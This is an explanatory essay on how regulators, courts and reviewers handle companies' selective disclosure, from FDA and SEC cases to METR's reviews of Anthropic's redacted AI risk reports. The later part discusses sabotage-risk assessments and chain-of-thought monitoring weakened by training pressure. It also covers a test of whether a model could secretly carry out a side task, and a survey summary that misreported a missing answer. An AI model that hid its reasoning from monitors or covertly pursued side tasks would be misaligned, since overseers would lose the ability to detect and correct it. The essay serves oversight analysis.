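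In February 2020 the FDA asked for lorcaserin's withdrawal after a trial with about 12,000 participants found slightly more cancers among people who took it. That doesn't prove that the rat study predicted the human result. The court case over whether Arena misled investors in 2009 depended on whether its statements matched what it knew then, so neither the drug's approval nor its withdrawal settles that question.

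### Sanofi and the unblinded trials

The French company Sanofi bought Genzyme in 2011, mostly for cash. Because the two companies disagreed about the value of Lemtrada, Genzyme's drug for multiple sclerosis, Sanofi also gave Genzyme's shareholders a tradable security called a contingent value right. It would pay $1 if the FDA approved Lemtrada for the disease by 31 March 2014, and more if sales reached certain levels.

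Patients and their doctors knew who was getting Lemtrada in its trials, though the people who rated the results did not. Lemtrada was given in two annual courses and the usual treatments were given daily or weekly, so hiding the difference would have been hard. But patients who know they are on a new drug may report their symptoms differently, and doctors may treat them differently. The FDA had been raising this problem since 2002. In 2007 it "strongly" recommended a fully blinded design, but said it might accept the trials if they showed an "extremely large effect". In 2011 it told Genzyme that the lack of blinding "remains a major concern".

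The offer documents still included Genzyme's estimate of a 90% chance that the approval payment would come due. Sanofi's chief executive later called the trial data "nothing short of stunning". Neither company disclosed the FDA's warnings. When the agency published them in November 2013, along with its reviewers' harsh assessments, the security fell from $2.00 to $0.77. The FDA rejected Lemtrada in December. It approved the drug in November 2014 without new late-stage trials, but too late to trigger the $1 payment.

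The Second Circuit ruled against the investors in *In re Sanofi Sec. Litig.* (2016), often called *Tongue v. Sanofi*. The judges treated the forecasts and the praise for the data as opinions and applied the Supreme Court's 2015 ruling in *Omnicare*. Under that ruling, even a sincere opinion can mislead if the speaker leaves out facts that conflict with what a reasonable investor would take from the opinion, but a reasonable investor does not expect every fact to support it.

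The judges saw no serious conflict. The FDA had said that a large effect might be enough, and the effect was large. Genzyme had disclosed the trial design, and the FDA had long stated publicly that it preferred fully blinded trials. The judges also thought that buyers of a complicated security tied to FDA approval should have expected the agency and the company to disagree during a review. They conceded that the investors would have been interested in the warnings and might have acted differently, but held that this did not entitle them to the information.

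### Why the outcomes differ

Arena and Sanofi both expressed confidence while withholding the FDA's doubts, and both drugs eventually won approval. The cases differ mainly in how closely those doubts related to what each company had said. Arena's Lief cited the animal studies as a reason for confidence, and one of those studies had prompted the FDA's doubts. Sanofi praised results that were in fact strong, and it did not claim that the FDA was satisfied with the trial design.

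What investors could find out for themselves also mattered. Anyone who read about Lemtrada's trials could see that they were not fully blinded and look up the FDA's general preference for trials that are. Arena's investors had no such clue about the rat tumours. The two courts were also deciding slightly different questions. The Ninth Circuit considered whether the investors had plausibly alleged scienter, while the Second Circuit considered whether Sanofi's opinions were misleading at all.

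The distinction makes sense, but it is weaker than it looks, because a regulator's repeated warnings about a particular trial are much stronger evidence than a general preference for blinding. An investor who knew about those warnings might reasonably have doubted the 90% estimate. We can't tell from the fall in price how much the warnings alone mattered, because the reviewers' final criticisms came out at the same time. Still, under *Sanofi*, a summary can be lawful even if it leaves out something its readers would have wanted.

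Later rulings have also favoured companies. In December 2023 the Second Circuit held that a company's reading of scientific data is reasonable as a matter of law if it is consistent with the FDA's eventual view, according to Cooley's *Second Circuit Highlights Difficulty in Pleading Fraud Claims* (2024). In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit held that an FDA warning letter does not by itself settle whether a company's statement was false, according to *Ninth Circuit Deems Company’s Snappy Slogan Inadequate Support for Securities Fraud* (2025) by Cooley, which represented the winning company. A gap between the company's account and the regulator's is therefore a reason to investigate, but it is not enough for investors to win.

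### Macquarie and the advantage of silence

The Supreme Court set a further limit in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024). Macquarie owned a business that stored a heavy fuel oil with a sulphur content of about 3%. In 2016 an international regulator adopted a rule capping sulphur in shipping fuel at 0.5% by 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the rule in its public offering documents. In 2018 it announced that customers were renting less storage, partly because the market for that oil had declined, and its shares fell 41%.

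The investor Moab Partners argued that Macquarie had broken Item 303, an SEC requirement to disclose known trends likely to have a material effect on the business, and that this violation alone was enough for a claim under Rule 10b-5(b). The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. The rule covers only omissions that make "statements made" misleading, so an investor has to identify such a statement. If a company says nothing on a subject, investors cannot sue under this provision, even if another rule required it to disclose the information.

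Companies can still be liable for staying silent. The SEC can punish a company that breaks Item 303, investors can sue if an omission turns something else the company said into a half-truth, and a separate law makes companies liable for leaving required facts out of the registration statement for a sale of securities. But under the ruling, a company is safer saying nothing than saying a little. In Lurie's sample, companies that issued no press release would have been harder to sue under Rule 10b-5(b) than those that gave one reason for the rejection and omitted the deaths, though the public learned least from the companies that said nothing.

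Publishing the FDA's letters makes it harder for companies to stay silent about them or describe them selectively. Investors can compare the letters with the company's statements, which is why Florence, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *FDA Pivots on Publishing Complete Response Letters*, warned companies of a greater risk of lawsuits. In *Arena* and *Sanofi*, too, investors first learned of the FDA's doubts from documents that the agency published.

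In these cases, the companies left information out of summaries they wrote themselves, and a summary can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. A careful reader of Lief's remarks in 2009 had no reason to ask about rats with tumours. Only someone who could compare his remarks with the FDA's file would have spotted the problem. An external reviewer with the full version of an AI risk report can make the same kind of comparison, if the developer lets the reviewer check its summaries and announcements as well as its redactions.

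## SEC filings: redacted contracts and undisclosed investigations

Arena and Sanofi chose their own words to describe their drugs' prospects, but the SEC requires companies to file the text of their important contracts. Item 601(b)(10) of Regulation S-K, the SEC's rulebook on what companies must disclose besides their accounts, covers every material contract made outside the ordinary course of business. A company must announce such a contract within four business days of signing it and file the text then or with its next regular report, according to *Redacted* (2023), an article from the SMU Cox business school. Investors can then check when a licence ends or how much a supplier has promised to deliver, unless the company has redacted those terms.

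### Applying for confidential treatment

Until April 2019, a company that wanted to cut commercial terms from a contract generally had to ask the SEC. Rule 406 governs requests about documents filed under the Securities Act, mainly for new share offerings. Rule 24b-2 governs requests about documents filed under the Exchange Act, such as annual reports. Both rules remain in force for companies that prefer them and for a few filings that have no alternative. SEC staff describe the procedure as follows:

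1. The company files the contract publicly without the confidential text, marks each gap, and notes that it has filed the missing text separately with the SEC.
2. It sends the SEC a complete copy on paper, with the confidential parts identified.
3. It names the Freedom of Information Act exemption that protects the text, usually Exemption 4, and argues that the exemption applies.
4. It explains in detail why investors don't need the text, and why the secrecy should last as long as it proposes.
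5. Staff raise any questions by telephone and ask for written answers. They then grant the request, let the company withdraw it, or deny it. The company can appeal a denial to the commissioners.

If staff grant the request, the SEC posts an order alongside the company's filings. Orders typically last no more than ten years, according to the Skadden lawyers Breheny, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Guide to Maintaining the Confidentiality of Commercially Sensitive Information*. When an order is about to expire, the company can refile the contract in full or ask for an extension. To extend an order less than three years old, the company only has to file a one-page form. For an older order, it has to submit the full contract and argue its case again, or switch to the newer rules described below.

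The SEC does not automatically publish the redacted text when an order expires. But it had to keep complete copies of the exhibits covered by the orders it had granted, and after an order expired it could release the text to anyone who filed a Freedom of Information request. Breheny, Brady and Kim warned companies about this in *A Guide to Redacting Commercially Sensitive Information From Exhibits*.

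When the SEC changed the system in 2019, it published the results of five years of requests:

| Fiscal year | Requests received | Revised to reduce the redactions | Withdrawn because the text was probably material | Denied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1,413 | 183 | 19 | 1 |
| 2015 | 1,369 | 139 | 14 | 0 |
| 2016 | 1,271 | 119 | 7 | 0 |
| 2017 | 1,226 | 137 | 4 | 0 |
| 2018 | 1,239 | 133 | 2 | 0 |

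The SEC denied only one of more than 6,500 requests, but that understates its staff's influence, since companies had to reduce their redactions in about 11% of cases before staff reached a decision. The EMA rejected three-quarters of the commercial redactions that companies proposed in its first year of publication. The two rejection rates aren't directly comparable, because the EMA counted individual redactions while the SEC counted whole requests, each of which could cover many. The SEC's figures also leave out any terms that companies never tried to hide because they expected staff to object.

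### Redaction without prior approval

In the FAST Act of 2015, mainly a road-funding law, Congress told the SEC to simplify its disclosure rules. In response, the SEC stopped requiring companies to get prior approval for most contract redactions, effective 2 April 2019. Commissioner Robert Jackson dissented (Dorsey & Whitney, 2019).

Under the new Item 601(b)(10)(iv), a company could redact terms it judged immaterial if it thought publishing them would probably cause it competitive harm. It no longer had to send the SEC the full contract or a justification unless staff asked. In November 2020, the SEC replaced the harm condition, following the Supreme Court's *Argus Leader* ruling on Exemption 4. Since March 2021, the company has had to conclude that the terms are immaterial and that it customarily and actually treats them as private.

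Cost was the main argument for the change. The law firm Fenwick told the SEC that legal fees alone had ranged from about $35,000 to more than $200,000 for seven requests it had worked on. FedEx had submitted 39 requests in one year. Two commenters, the Council of Institutional Investors and the consumer group Public Citizen, objected that companies would redact much more if they no longer had to ask.

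The SEC answered that the principles for what a company could redact had not changed and that staff could still examine any contract. It conceded that companies might hide some text that staff would have made them publish, but expected this to be rare because staff had denied so few requests. This reasoning is weak because staff had been getting companies to reduce their redactions in about 140 requests a year, even when every applicant knew that staff would check.

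The SEC still requires companies to mark redactions. The company must note in its list of exhibits that parts of the contract are missing, and state on the contract's first page that it has left out information that is immaterial and that it treats as private. It must also put brackets, often around three asterisks, wherever it has cut text. The brackets show where text is missing but not how much, so they could replace a price or several paragraphs. The first-page statement gives the same general reasons for every redaction.

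A company can also omit whole schedules and attachments that contain no material information, but it must briefly list their contents so readers know what kind of document is missing.

### How SEC staff can restore the text

SEC staff check only some redacted contracts. A company usually learns that staff are checking its contract when they send a letter asking for a complete paper copy with the redactions highlighted. Breheny and colleagues advise companies not to defend their redactions at that stage, because a written defence might reveal confidential information.

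If staff have doubts after reading the full text, they send a comment letter asking the company to justify the redactions. They may question whether the terms are immaterial or whether the company keeps them private. If the company's answers don't satisfy staff, they can require it to refile the contract with fewer redactions and amend the original report.

The SEC publishes its first letter and the letter that closes the review, but not the staff's comments or the company's answers. A company that files a new version doesn't have to explain why, partly because the SEC worried that an explanation would make the restored text seem more important than it was. Readers can still compare the two versions to see exactly what the company restored, but only for contracts the staff selected for review.

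Two other changes have made the redacted text harder to recover. If a company follows the right procedure, SEC staff return or destroy its full copy after the review, so a later Freedom of Information request cannot reach it. The new redactions also have no expiry date, as Wilhelm and Byrne point out in *Silent Treatment*. Under the old system, each company at least had to justify a time limit, and the government kept a complete copy in the meantime.

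### What makes a contract term material

Companies now make the first decision themselves, so what they consider material matters a great deal. The legal definition comes from *TSC Industries v. Northway*, a 1976 Supreme Court case about what shareholders should have been told before voting on the sale of their company's assets. An omitted fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would think it significantly altered the "total mix" of available information.

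The court rejected a looser test that would have covered any fact a shareholder might find important. Justice Thurgood Marshall worried that companies would protect themselves by burying shareholders in trivial information. The SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, cites that concern in *SEC Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, where he explains why he has ordered a review of the whole regulation.

Under this definition, the same term can be material in one company and immaterial in another. A large manufacturer might sensibly redact the price it charges one of its thousand customers, but a start-up with a single customer would find it much harder to argue that the price is immaterial. Materiality also depends on what investors already know. If a company reports its total royalty income, for example, the royalty rate in one small licence may add little.

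Thompson, Urcan and Yoon (2022), in *Do Companies Redact Material Information From Confidential SEC Filings?*, call the 2019 conditions "inherently contradictory" because they doubt that information valuable enough to help a competitor could be unimportant to an investor. One contract that made them suspicious covered the prices, quantities and ingredients of an aloe vera gel. Both conditions can hold, and probably do for the large manufacturer's single price, but the doubt is reasonable for small companies that rely on a few contracts. Replacing the harm condition removed the formal contradiction but did not make the hidden terms any less important to investors.

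### Evidence from prices and trades

Researchers can test whether redacted terms matter by studying how people trade when companies hide them. A dealer in a company's shares risks trading with someone who knows more, and charges for that risk by widening the gap between the buying and selling prices. In *Redacted Disclosure*, Verrecchia and Weber (2006) found that the part of the gap that covers this risk grew when companies redacted contracts. Trading volume also fell, and large orders moved the price more.

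Companies in competitive industries and companies with losses were more likely to redact, while those issuing long-term debt were less likely. The effect of competition suggests companies were protecting secrets from rivals. The effect of losses is harder to interpret, because a struggling company may want to hide poor terms but may also be especially vulnerable to competitors. The wider gap between dealers' buying and selling prices shows that dealers feared trading with better-informed people, but it doesn't show that the redacted terms were bad.

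The cost to companies is clearest when they first sell shares to the public. *Redacting Proprietary Information at the Initial Public Offering* (Boone, 2016) describes a study by Boone, Ioannis Floros and Shane Johnson of 2,199 such offerings between 1996 and 2011. About 40% of the companies redacted at least one material contract. After adjusting for other influences, the researchers found that these companies' shares rose about seven percentage points more on their first day of trading than those of companies that redacted nothing. The average rise was about 21%. A first-day rise means the company could have charged more for its shares, so on a $100 million offering, seven points is worth about $7 million.

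In the three years after redacting, companies were more profitable and grew their sales faster than others in their industries. Their insiders also sold shares more slowly than insiders at other companies. The companies' share prices were more volatile at first, but the difference disappeared by the fourth year, as investors saw how the businesses performed. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that most redactions hide bad news.

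The companies that redacted were younger, spent more on research and were more often backed by venture capital, so they might have grown quickly even without redacting. A good average could also mask a minority of companies with something to hide.

In *Do Firms Redact Information from Material Contracts to Conceal Bad News?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022), the accounting professors Bao, Kim and Su report evidence of such a minority. To detect bad news that managers had not made public, they looked at short selling, in which investors bet that a share price will fall. Short sellers often know some of what managers know. The researchers estimated how much short selling a company's ordinary characteristics would predict and treated any excess as a sign of hidden bad news.

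Companies with more of this unexplained short selling requested confidential treatment more often in the next quarter. Requests made when it was high tended to be followed by weaker profits and share prices, while those made when it was low tended to be followed by better results. The link with bad news was stronger at companies that faced less risk of lawsuits, had less oversight from large investors, or gave their chief executives stronger share-based incentives.

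The results in Bao et al. suggest that companies used confidential treatment both to protect secrets and to hide bad news, even though SEC staff reviewed every request. Staff asked whether the redacted text was material, but a company could have a bad motive for hiding terms that seemed unimportant on their own. The evidence is indirect, though. A troubled company may attract short sellers and also renegotiate many contracts, which would produce more redactions without any attempt to deceive.

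The professors also mention Tesla, which made almost 3,000 redactions across two quarters of 2017 in which it lost $955 million. The total is reason for suspicion, but a few long supply agreements with many prices could produce a lot of redactions. Readers can't tell from the total whether any of the redactions hid bad news.

Thompson and colleagues studied contracts filed between January 2007 and April 2019. They measured how quickly each company's share price moved towards the level it reached 253 trading days after the filing, and found that it moved more slowly when the contract had redactions. Insiders, such as executives and directors, can know the missing terms, and they bought and sold more shares immediately after their companies filed redacted contracts. Neither difference would be expected if the hidden terms were unimportant.

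Bao, Gong and Su found that insiders who sold after such filings made larger profits over the next six months, particularly when the company had private bad news or the contract concerned research or licensing. They interpret insiders' purchases as a way to show confidence in the company. Neither study proves that an insider traded because of a particular redacted clause, since insiders know many other things about their companies. Together, the studies still make it likely that at least some of the redacted terms were economically important.

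*The Impact of Trade Secrecy Protection on Audit Pricing* (2025), which covers 73,517 company-years from 2000 to 2019, found that companies that redacted contracts paid significantly higher audit fees, even though auditors can see the full contracts. The difference was clearest for contracts with suppliers and customers and for licences, software and patents. It was smaller for companies that used one of the four largest audit firms or had kept the same auditor for a long time.

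The researchers think auditors charge redacting companies more because they see redaction as a warning about the client or about possible lawsuits. That is plausible, but the fees may be higher simply because complicated contracts take longer to audit. The fees alone therefore don't show that auditors found hidden problems.

### What happened after prior approval ended

Companies redacted more after the SEC stopped requiring prior approval. SMU Cox reports that Thompson, Urcan and Yoon found a 23% increase in how often companies redacted. Wilhelm and Byrne searched SEC filings for the phrases that mark redacted contracts and other exhibits. They estimated an average of 2,635 redacted exhibits a year from 2012 to 2018, then 4,968 in 2021 and 4,247 in 2022, which was still 61% above the earlier average. Redacted exhibits also rose from about 11% of the two main types of contract filing in 2018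 to 19% in 2022, so growth in contract filings doesn't fully explain the increase.

The two estimates differ partly because the researchers counted different things over different periods. Wilhelm and Byrne also had to change their search terms in 2019, when the required wording changed, which could have affected their count. Still, both estimates show an increase, and it is probably too large for the change in wording to explain all of it.

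More redactions do not necessarily mean more hidden risk. Some companies probably published harmless terms before 2019 because applying to redact them cost too much, and could redact them cheaply afterwards. Others may have taken advantage of the lighter checks. Under the old system, 11% of requests needed changes. At the same rate, staff would have reduced the redactions in about 460 of the 2022 exhibits. This estimate is rough because one request could cover several exhibits and companies may have changed what they redact.

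The best evidence on whether the extra redactions mattered is mixed. Thompson and colleagues found that insider trading after redacted filings became more pronounced once prior approval ended, which suggests that companies were hiding more information valuable to insiders. But they also found that share prices did not adjust any more slowly, which suggests that ordinary investors did not lose much more than they already had under the old system. Neither finding shows which companies redacted too much, which only someone with the full contracts could determine.

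### Undisclosed investigations

The SEC normally investigates in private, and a company also does not have to disclose an SEC investigation of its conduct just because one exists. It may have to disclose the investigation if another rule requires it or if silence would make an earlier statement a half-truth.

*Undisclosed SEC Investigations*, a 2019 working paper by Blackburne, Kepler, Quinn and Taylor, used previously non-public records of investigations that the SEC closed between 2000 and 2017 to examine how often companies choose to tell investors about them. Companies initially disclosed only 19% of the investigations. The investigations tended to precede substantial declines in company performance, so shareholders had good reason to want to know about them. Insiders also sold unusually large amounts of stock during the undisclosed investigations that had the worst outcomes.

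The investigations didn't necessarily cause those declines, since the SEC may have started investigating because a company was already in trouble. Disclosing an investigation would still have been just as useful to investors, who would have learned that a problem was serious enough to attract the SEC's attention.

Some analysts found a way to learn about open SEC investigations. They asked the SEC under the Freedom of Information Act for its investigative records on a company. Exemption 7(A) of the act lets an agency withhold law enforcement records if releasing them could reasonably be expected to interfere with enforcement proceedings, and an agency that refuses a request normally has to give its reason. If the SEC cited 7(A), the analysts inferred that it probably had an open investigation connected with the company. Probes Reporter, a research firm, built a business on such requests.

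The SEC had successfully withheld the documents, but its reason for doing so gave away part of what it wanted to keep secret. This conflict is the subject of a paper by Coleman, Merkley and colleagues, *Does the Freedom of Information Act Foil the Securities and Exchange Commission’s Intent ...?*

How much an analyst should infer from a refusal depends partly on how common investigations are. Suppose an analyst asks the SEC about 1,000 companies, 100 of which are under investigation. Suppose also that the SEC cites the enforcement exemption for 80% of those 100, and for 5% of the other 900 because their records are relevant to investigations of someone else. The analyst will receive 80 refusals about companies under investigation and 45 about companies that are not, so 64% of the refusals will be about companies under investigation. If only 20 of the 1,000 companies are under investigation,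 the same rates produce 16 refusals about those companies and 49 about the others, and the share falls to about 25%.

The inference can fail for several practical reasons:

- The SEC may be investigating a supplier, a former employee or someone who traded the company's shares, and hold records about the company only for that purpose.
- The investigation may be minor, or may end without any action against the company. An open file is not a finding of wrongdoing.
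- The refusal describes the SEC's records when staff answered the request. An investigation may close soon afterwards, and the SEC will not necessarily tell the analyst.
- A response that finds no records doesn't clear the company. The request may have been too narrow, staff may have searched in the wrong place, or an investigation may begin the next day.

An analyst can reduce these errors by repeating the request, asking about specific people or subjects, and comparing the answer with the company's own filings. If a company says it knows of no investigation and the SEC cites 7(A), the analyst has good reason to ask further but does not yet have evidence that the company lied, because the investigation may be of somebody else and the company may not know about it.

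The same reasoning applies to redactions with different labels. Readers can learn something about the missing text from its label if the author would have labeled different text differently or not at all. If the author gives the same general reason for every redaction, readers learn much less, but they also have less to challenge.

US agencies sometimes refuse to confirm or deny that they have records, to avoid revealing whether the records exist. This works only if an agency gives the same answer when it has no records. If the SEC told most analysts that it had found no records and refused to comment only when it had an open investigation, analysts would soon learn that a refusal meant an investigation.

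## Anthropic's redacted risk reports and their outside reviewers

SEC staff who doubt a company's redactions can request the full contract and make the company refile it with fewer redactions, while readers of Anthropic's risk reports mostly have to rely on promises in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, covers what Anthropic may redact, what it must tell readers about each redaction, and when it must show the full version to an outside reviewer. The law may also require some of this, but the policy is voluntary, and Anthropic can change it with its board's approval.

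### What the policy requires

Anthropic says its reasons for redaction "include but are not limited to" legal compliance, intellectual property, public safety and privacy. It promises to disclose that each redaction exists and to try to justify it briefly, though it warns that the justification will often be "very high-level". The EMA would reject such a justification from a drug company, which has to explain how disclosing particular words would cause a particular harm.

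Version 3.4 introduced the duty to disclose each redaction. Anthropic notes in the change log that its previous risk report already met this standard, which suggests that the standard is not demanding. In the contents list of Anthropic's February report, appendix 7.7 appears only as "[Appendix redacted]", so readers can tell that a whole appendix is missing but not what it was about.

An outside review is compulsory only if a report meets two conditions at once:

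1. It covers a "highly capable" model. Anthropic applies this term once its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or once AI has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress.
2. It is "significantly redacted". This means that the redactions hide information "a reasonable external safety researcher would consider important" in judging the overall risk, and that someone with only the public version therefore can't meaningfully assess whether they agree with the conclusions.

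The second condition resembles the legal definition of a material fact, with a safety researcher in place of the investor, but it is harder to meet. Anthropic can redact an important fact without the report counting as significantly redacted, as long as readers can still judge the conclusions. The company's chief executive, its board, the officer responsible for the policy, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (a separate body that helps oversee Anthropic) can each decide that a report meets the definition, but outsiders can't.

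The first condition rules out even more reports. In August 2026 Anthropic judged that its models could not yet replace its research staff, according to thezvi, and that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, according to The Next Web. Because the definition of a highly capable model depends only on AI research, Anthropic could have redacted its entire chapter on biological weapons that month without being required to get an outside review. Since April 2026, the Trust has been able to request a review of any report.

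When a review takes place, the policy gives the reviewer good access. Anthropic may withhold only what the law forbids it to share, or what it would lose legal rights by sharing, and it asks for public comments within 30 days. The reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, its staff on the review can't have close personal relationships there, and the Trust must approve the choice. But Anthropic can give different chapters to different reviewers, which lets biologists review the biology but may mean that nobody outside the company reads the whole argument.

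Employees provide another check. Anthropic promises to show the full version to at least 200 of them, who can object if they think the public version hides too much. Until July, it had promised to show that version to all staff with regular clearance, but it narrowed the group because some information was both important to the risk assessment and too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. It would still be hard to keep 200 people quiet about a dishonest redaction, though they all work for the company that made it.

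### A material fact that METR agreed to withhold

METR reviewed Anthropic's redactions before the policy required risk reports. In 2025 Anthropic wrote a pilot report on sabotage, the risk that a model acting on its own would do something that contributes to a later catastrophe. Anthropic called it a risk report because it wanted to describe the existing level of risk, not to argue that the risk had reached a level set in advance. Anthropic (2025) redacted text that could help people misuse its models, or that was commercially sensitive "to a degree not justified by any commensurate public benefit". It gave METR all the redacted text and asked it to publish its opinion of the redactions.

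In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers applied four criteria, which are now in Anthropic's policy too:

- scope, meaning what kind of text Anthropic had removed and how much
- justification, meaning whether they agreed with the published reasons
- balance between the company's legitimate interests and the public's interest in transparency
- materiality, meaning whether the hidden text mattered to any of their own disagreements with the report.

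The redactions were fairly small and covered details of how Anthropic filters its training data and trains its models, how the models differ from one generation to the next, and the status of some internal research. METR confirmed that Anthropic had marked each redaction where it occurred, which readers of the public version can't check on their own.

METR considered two of the redacted subjects material. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4 wasn't capable enough to be dangerous in this way, and that the newer Opus 4.1 was similar enough for the same assessment to cover it. Both claims depended partly on comparisons between models, one of which used "effective compute", an estimate of how much computation a model's performance would have taken with a fixed set of algorithms. The reviewers asked Anthropic to summarise this information for the public. The final report disclosed that METR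 had received an estimate of the increase in effective compute, along with some details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR accepted that the rest should stay secret because it could help competitors.

SEC staff and the EMA would normally insist on publishing information this important. METR accepted a compromise in which the public gets the opinion of someone who has seen the information instead of the information itself. This is reasonable if the reviewer can check the information. The public relied on METR most for the question of effective compute, but METR wrote that it could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates, so it had to rely on Anthropic.

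The same kind of information came up again in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Anthropic's next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic argued in the published report that Opus 4.6 was so similar to Opus 4.5 that it was very unlikely to have developed dangerous goals. It privately told METR how the scale and training had changed between the two models. Partly because of this information, METR concluded that the changes might be too large for Opus 4.5's good behaviour to offer strong reassurance about Opus 4.6. METR classed this as a minor issue because other evidence supported Anthropic's conclusion.

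Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the April report on Mythos Preview, has a similar gap. In the section on experience with earlier models, Anthropic discloses in a footnote that it removed "some content" to protect intellectual property. It also concedes in that section that the jump in capability was larger than between previous releases, so it gives the comparison with earlier models less weight than before. These comparisons are hard to publish because details of how a new model differs from the last one are valuable to competitors and are also a premise of the safety argument. Readers could apply IQWiG's rule by giving the comparison no credit and judging the risk from the remaining evidence.

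### Five redactions and their labels

The Opus 4.6 sabotage report had five redactions, each with a footnote. Anthropic labelled four of them as intellectual property and one as public safety. METR read all five passages and thought that publishing them would put Anthropic at some disadvantage, while the public would learn little more about the risk. The redacted text also had little influence on METR's conclusions.

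METR did have small complaints. One of the four passages labelled as intellectual property was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. For the fifth passage, METR would have preferred the label "public safety and operational security". Operational security concerns the company's own defences, so readers would have known from the longer label that Anthropic was also protecting itself. METR also thought Anthropic could publish some information from one of the passages with little downside.

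These are minor points, and METR considered the labels acceptable overall. But the label is often all a reader learns about a redaction, and METR could have improved two of the five. The EMA can reject a redaction for such a mismatch, but METR could only record its view.

METR has not reviewed the redactions that involve the greatest hazard. Its review of the February 2026 risk report covered only the section on automated research. METR said it did not review the two sections on chemical and biological weapons, and it lacks expertise in those weapons. One of those two sections contains the safeguard that Anthropic redacted for public safety (Section 4.5.2.8). METR approved the redactions in the sabotage reports, but that approval doesn't cover the redaction of this safeguard.

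### The survey of 16 employees

Anthropic didn't ask METR to comment on any redactions to the section on automated research, but METR criticised that section most severely, in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

Anthropic argued that the risk was very low because Opus 4.6 couldn't yet do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Most of its tests had become too easy to settle this, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace such a researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Five people initially gave answers other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had had a different or easier threshold in mind, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Its report then stated that none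 of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

When METR asked for details, Anthropic disclosed that one of the five had never directly answered the question. An accurate summary would have been that 15 participants thought the model had less than a 50% chance of meeting the threshold and one had not answered. METR described the mistake as counting a missing response as a negative one.

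METR had repeated the error in its March review of the sabotage report, which cited the same survey. It wrote that all five had changed their answers to negative ones, relying on Anthropic's published description, which gave no indication that an answer was missing. The mistake was discovered only because METR returned to the survey and asked more questions. Reading the redacted passages would not have revealed it, because the error was in Anthropic's public text.

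One missing answer out of 16 changes little. METR's main objection was that the survey couldn't have supported the conclusion even if it had been summarized perfectly. The lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who thought the chance was 40% would have chosen the same answer as someone who thought it was nearly zero, but only the second would agree that the risk was very low. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%.

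The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Anthropic told employees in the introduction that the survey was one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached a higher safety level, and the crucial question was in a table about capabilities "we don't expect to see". Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on them, but it had seen only summaries of those conversations.

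METR also objected to Anthropic's reasoning. Anthropic had considered whether AI could fully automate research, but METR argued that AI might speed research up dramatically while people still chose the direction. METR thought AI research would probably be automated before research on dangerous subjects such as biology, though it said this had not been demonstrated.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without a credible report that the model was automating a dangerous field of research. With only the evidence in Anthropic's report, it would probably have disagreed. This finding is more useful than simple approval because readers learn that the conclusion was probably right but that the report had not established it.

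The finding also shows how timing limits these reviews. In March, too, METR wrote that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That kind of evidence doesn't exist when a company decides whether to release a model, so a reviewer who had to give an opinion at that point would have needed much more from Anthropic.

### What METR learned by asking questions

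During the 2025 review, METR gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm. As with the survey, these questions led to more corrections than the redacted text did. One assumption concerned the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Anthropic partly relied on that reasoning to detect bad intentions, but that reasoning is less trustworthy if training has rewarded or penalised its content.

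Anthropic first replied that any such training pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

Anthropic evidently did not know how large the problem was. In its August 2026 report, which thezvi quotes at length, it disclosed that it had accidentally exposed grading to the chain of thought in several recent models. It estimated that this affected 0.2% of training episodes for Opus 4.6 and 5.1% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic had believed that it had removed almost all the sources of the problem, but then found more. METR's question in 2025 had therefore concerned a real weakness, which even the full version of the first draft had understated.

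In the March review, METR asked about more than two dozen points. It learned, for example, that an automated check of training tasks had failed to run on 4% of them, though a basic human review had found nothing more worrying in those tasks than in the rest. It also learned that a test of whether the model could secretly carry out a second task had methodological problems, and that the model was probably worse at this than Anthropic had reported. This finding was reassuring about the model but made METR slightly more suspicious of Anthropic's other experiments.

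Anthropic's report left these facts out without redacting them, so it had no marks to show that they were missing. METR published them in its own review, but it did not assess whether Anthropic should have included everything from their correspondence. The count of five redactions is therefore a poor measure of how much relevant information was missing from the report.

A reviewer's questions can also make the public record harder to follow, because the company may fix a problem before anyone else hears of it. An earlier draft of METR's 2025 review listed 17 minor and six significant issues, while the published review listed nine minor and three significant ones, some of them new. In 2026 METR began publishing two reviews, one of the report as it first received it and one of the corrected version. Anthropic's corrections to the Opus 4.6 sabotage report removed two significant issues and six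 minor ones, and readers can see what they were because METR published both reviews. METR (2026) expected the public report to change to match the corrected version, though not necessarily word for word.

### What METR could check and publish

METR signed a mutual nondisclosure agreement with Anthropic, so Anthropic read each review before publication. METR considered this reasonable because the material was sensitive. In 2025 the two had an informal understanding that Anthropic would check for leaks of confidential information rather than approve the conclusions, and Anthropic changed nothing. In March 2026 METR reworded its description of one minor issue to reveal less about how training had changed between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and there were no changes in May.

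For the two 2026 reviews, however, Anthropic could also veto publication. METR attributed this to the process still being a pilot, and wants to limit Anthropic's control to redactions in future. Anthropic did provide one safeguard by letting METR say publicly throughout that it was reviewing the report. If no review had appeared, outsiders would have noticed, much as analysts can learn something from an SEC refusal. Even an unused veto can make a reviewer more cautious, though this one evidently didn't prevent METR from publishing its criticism of the survey.

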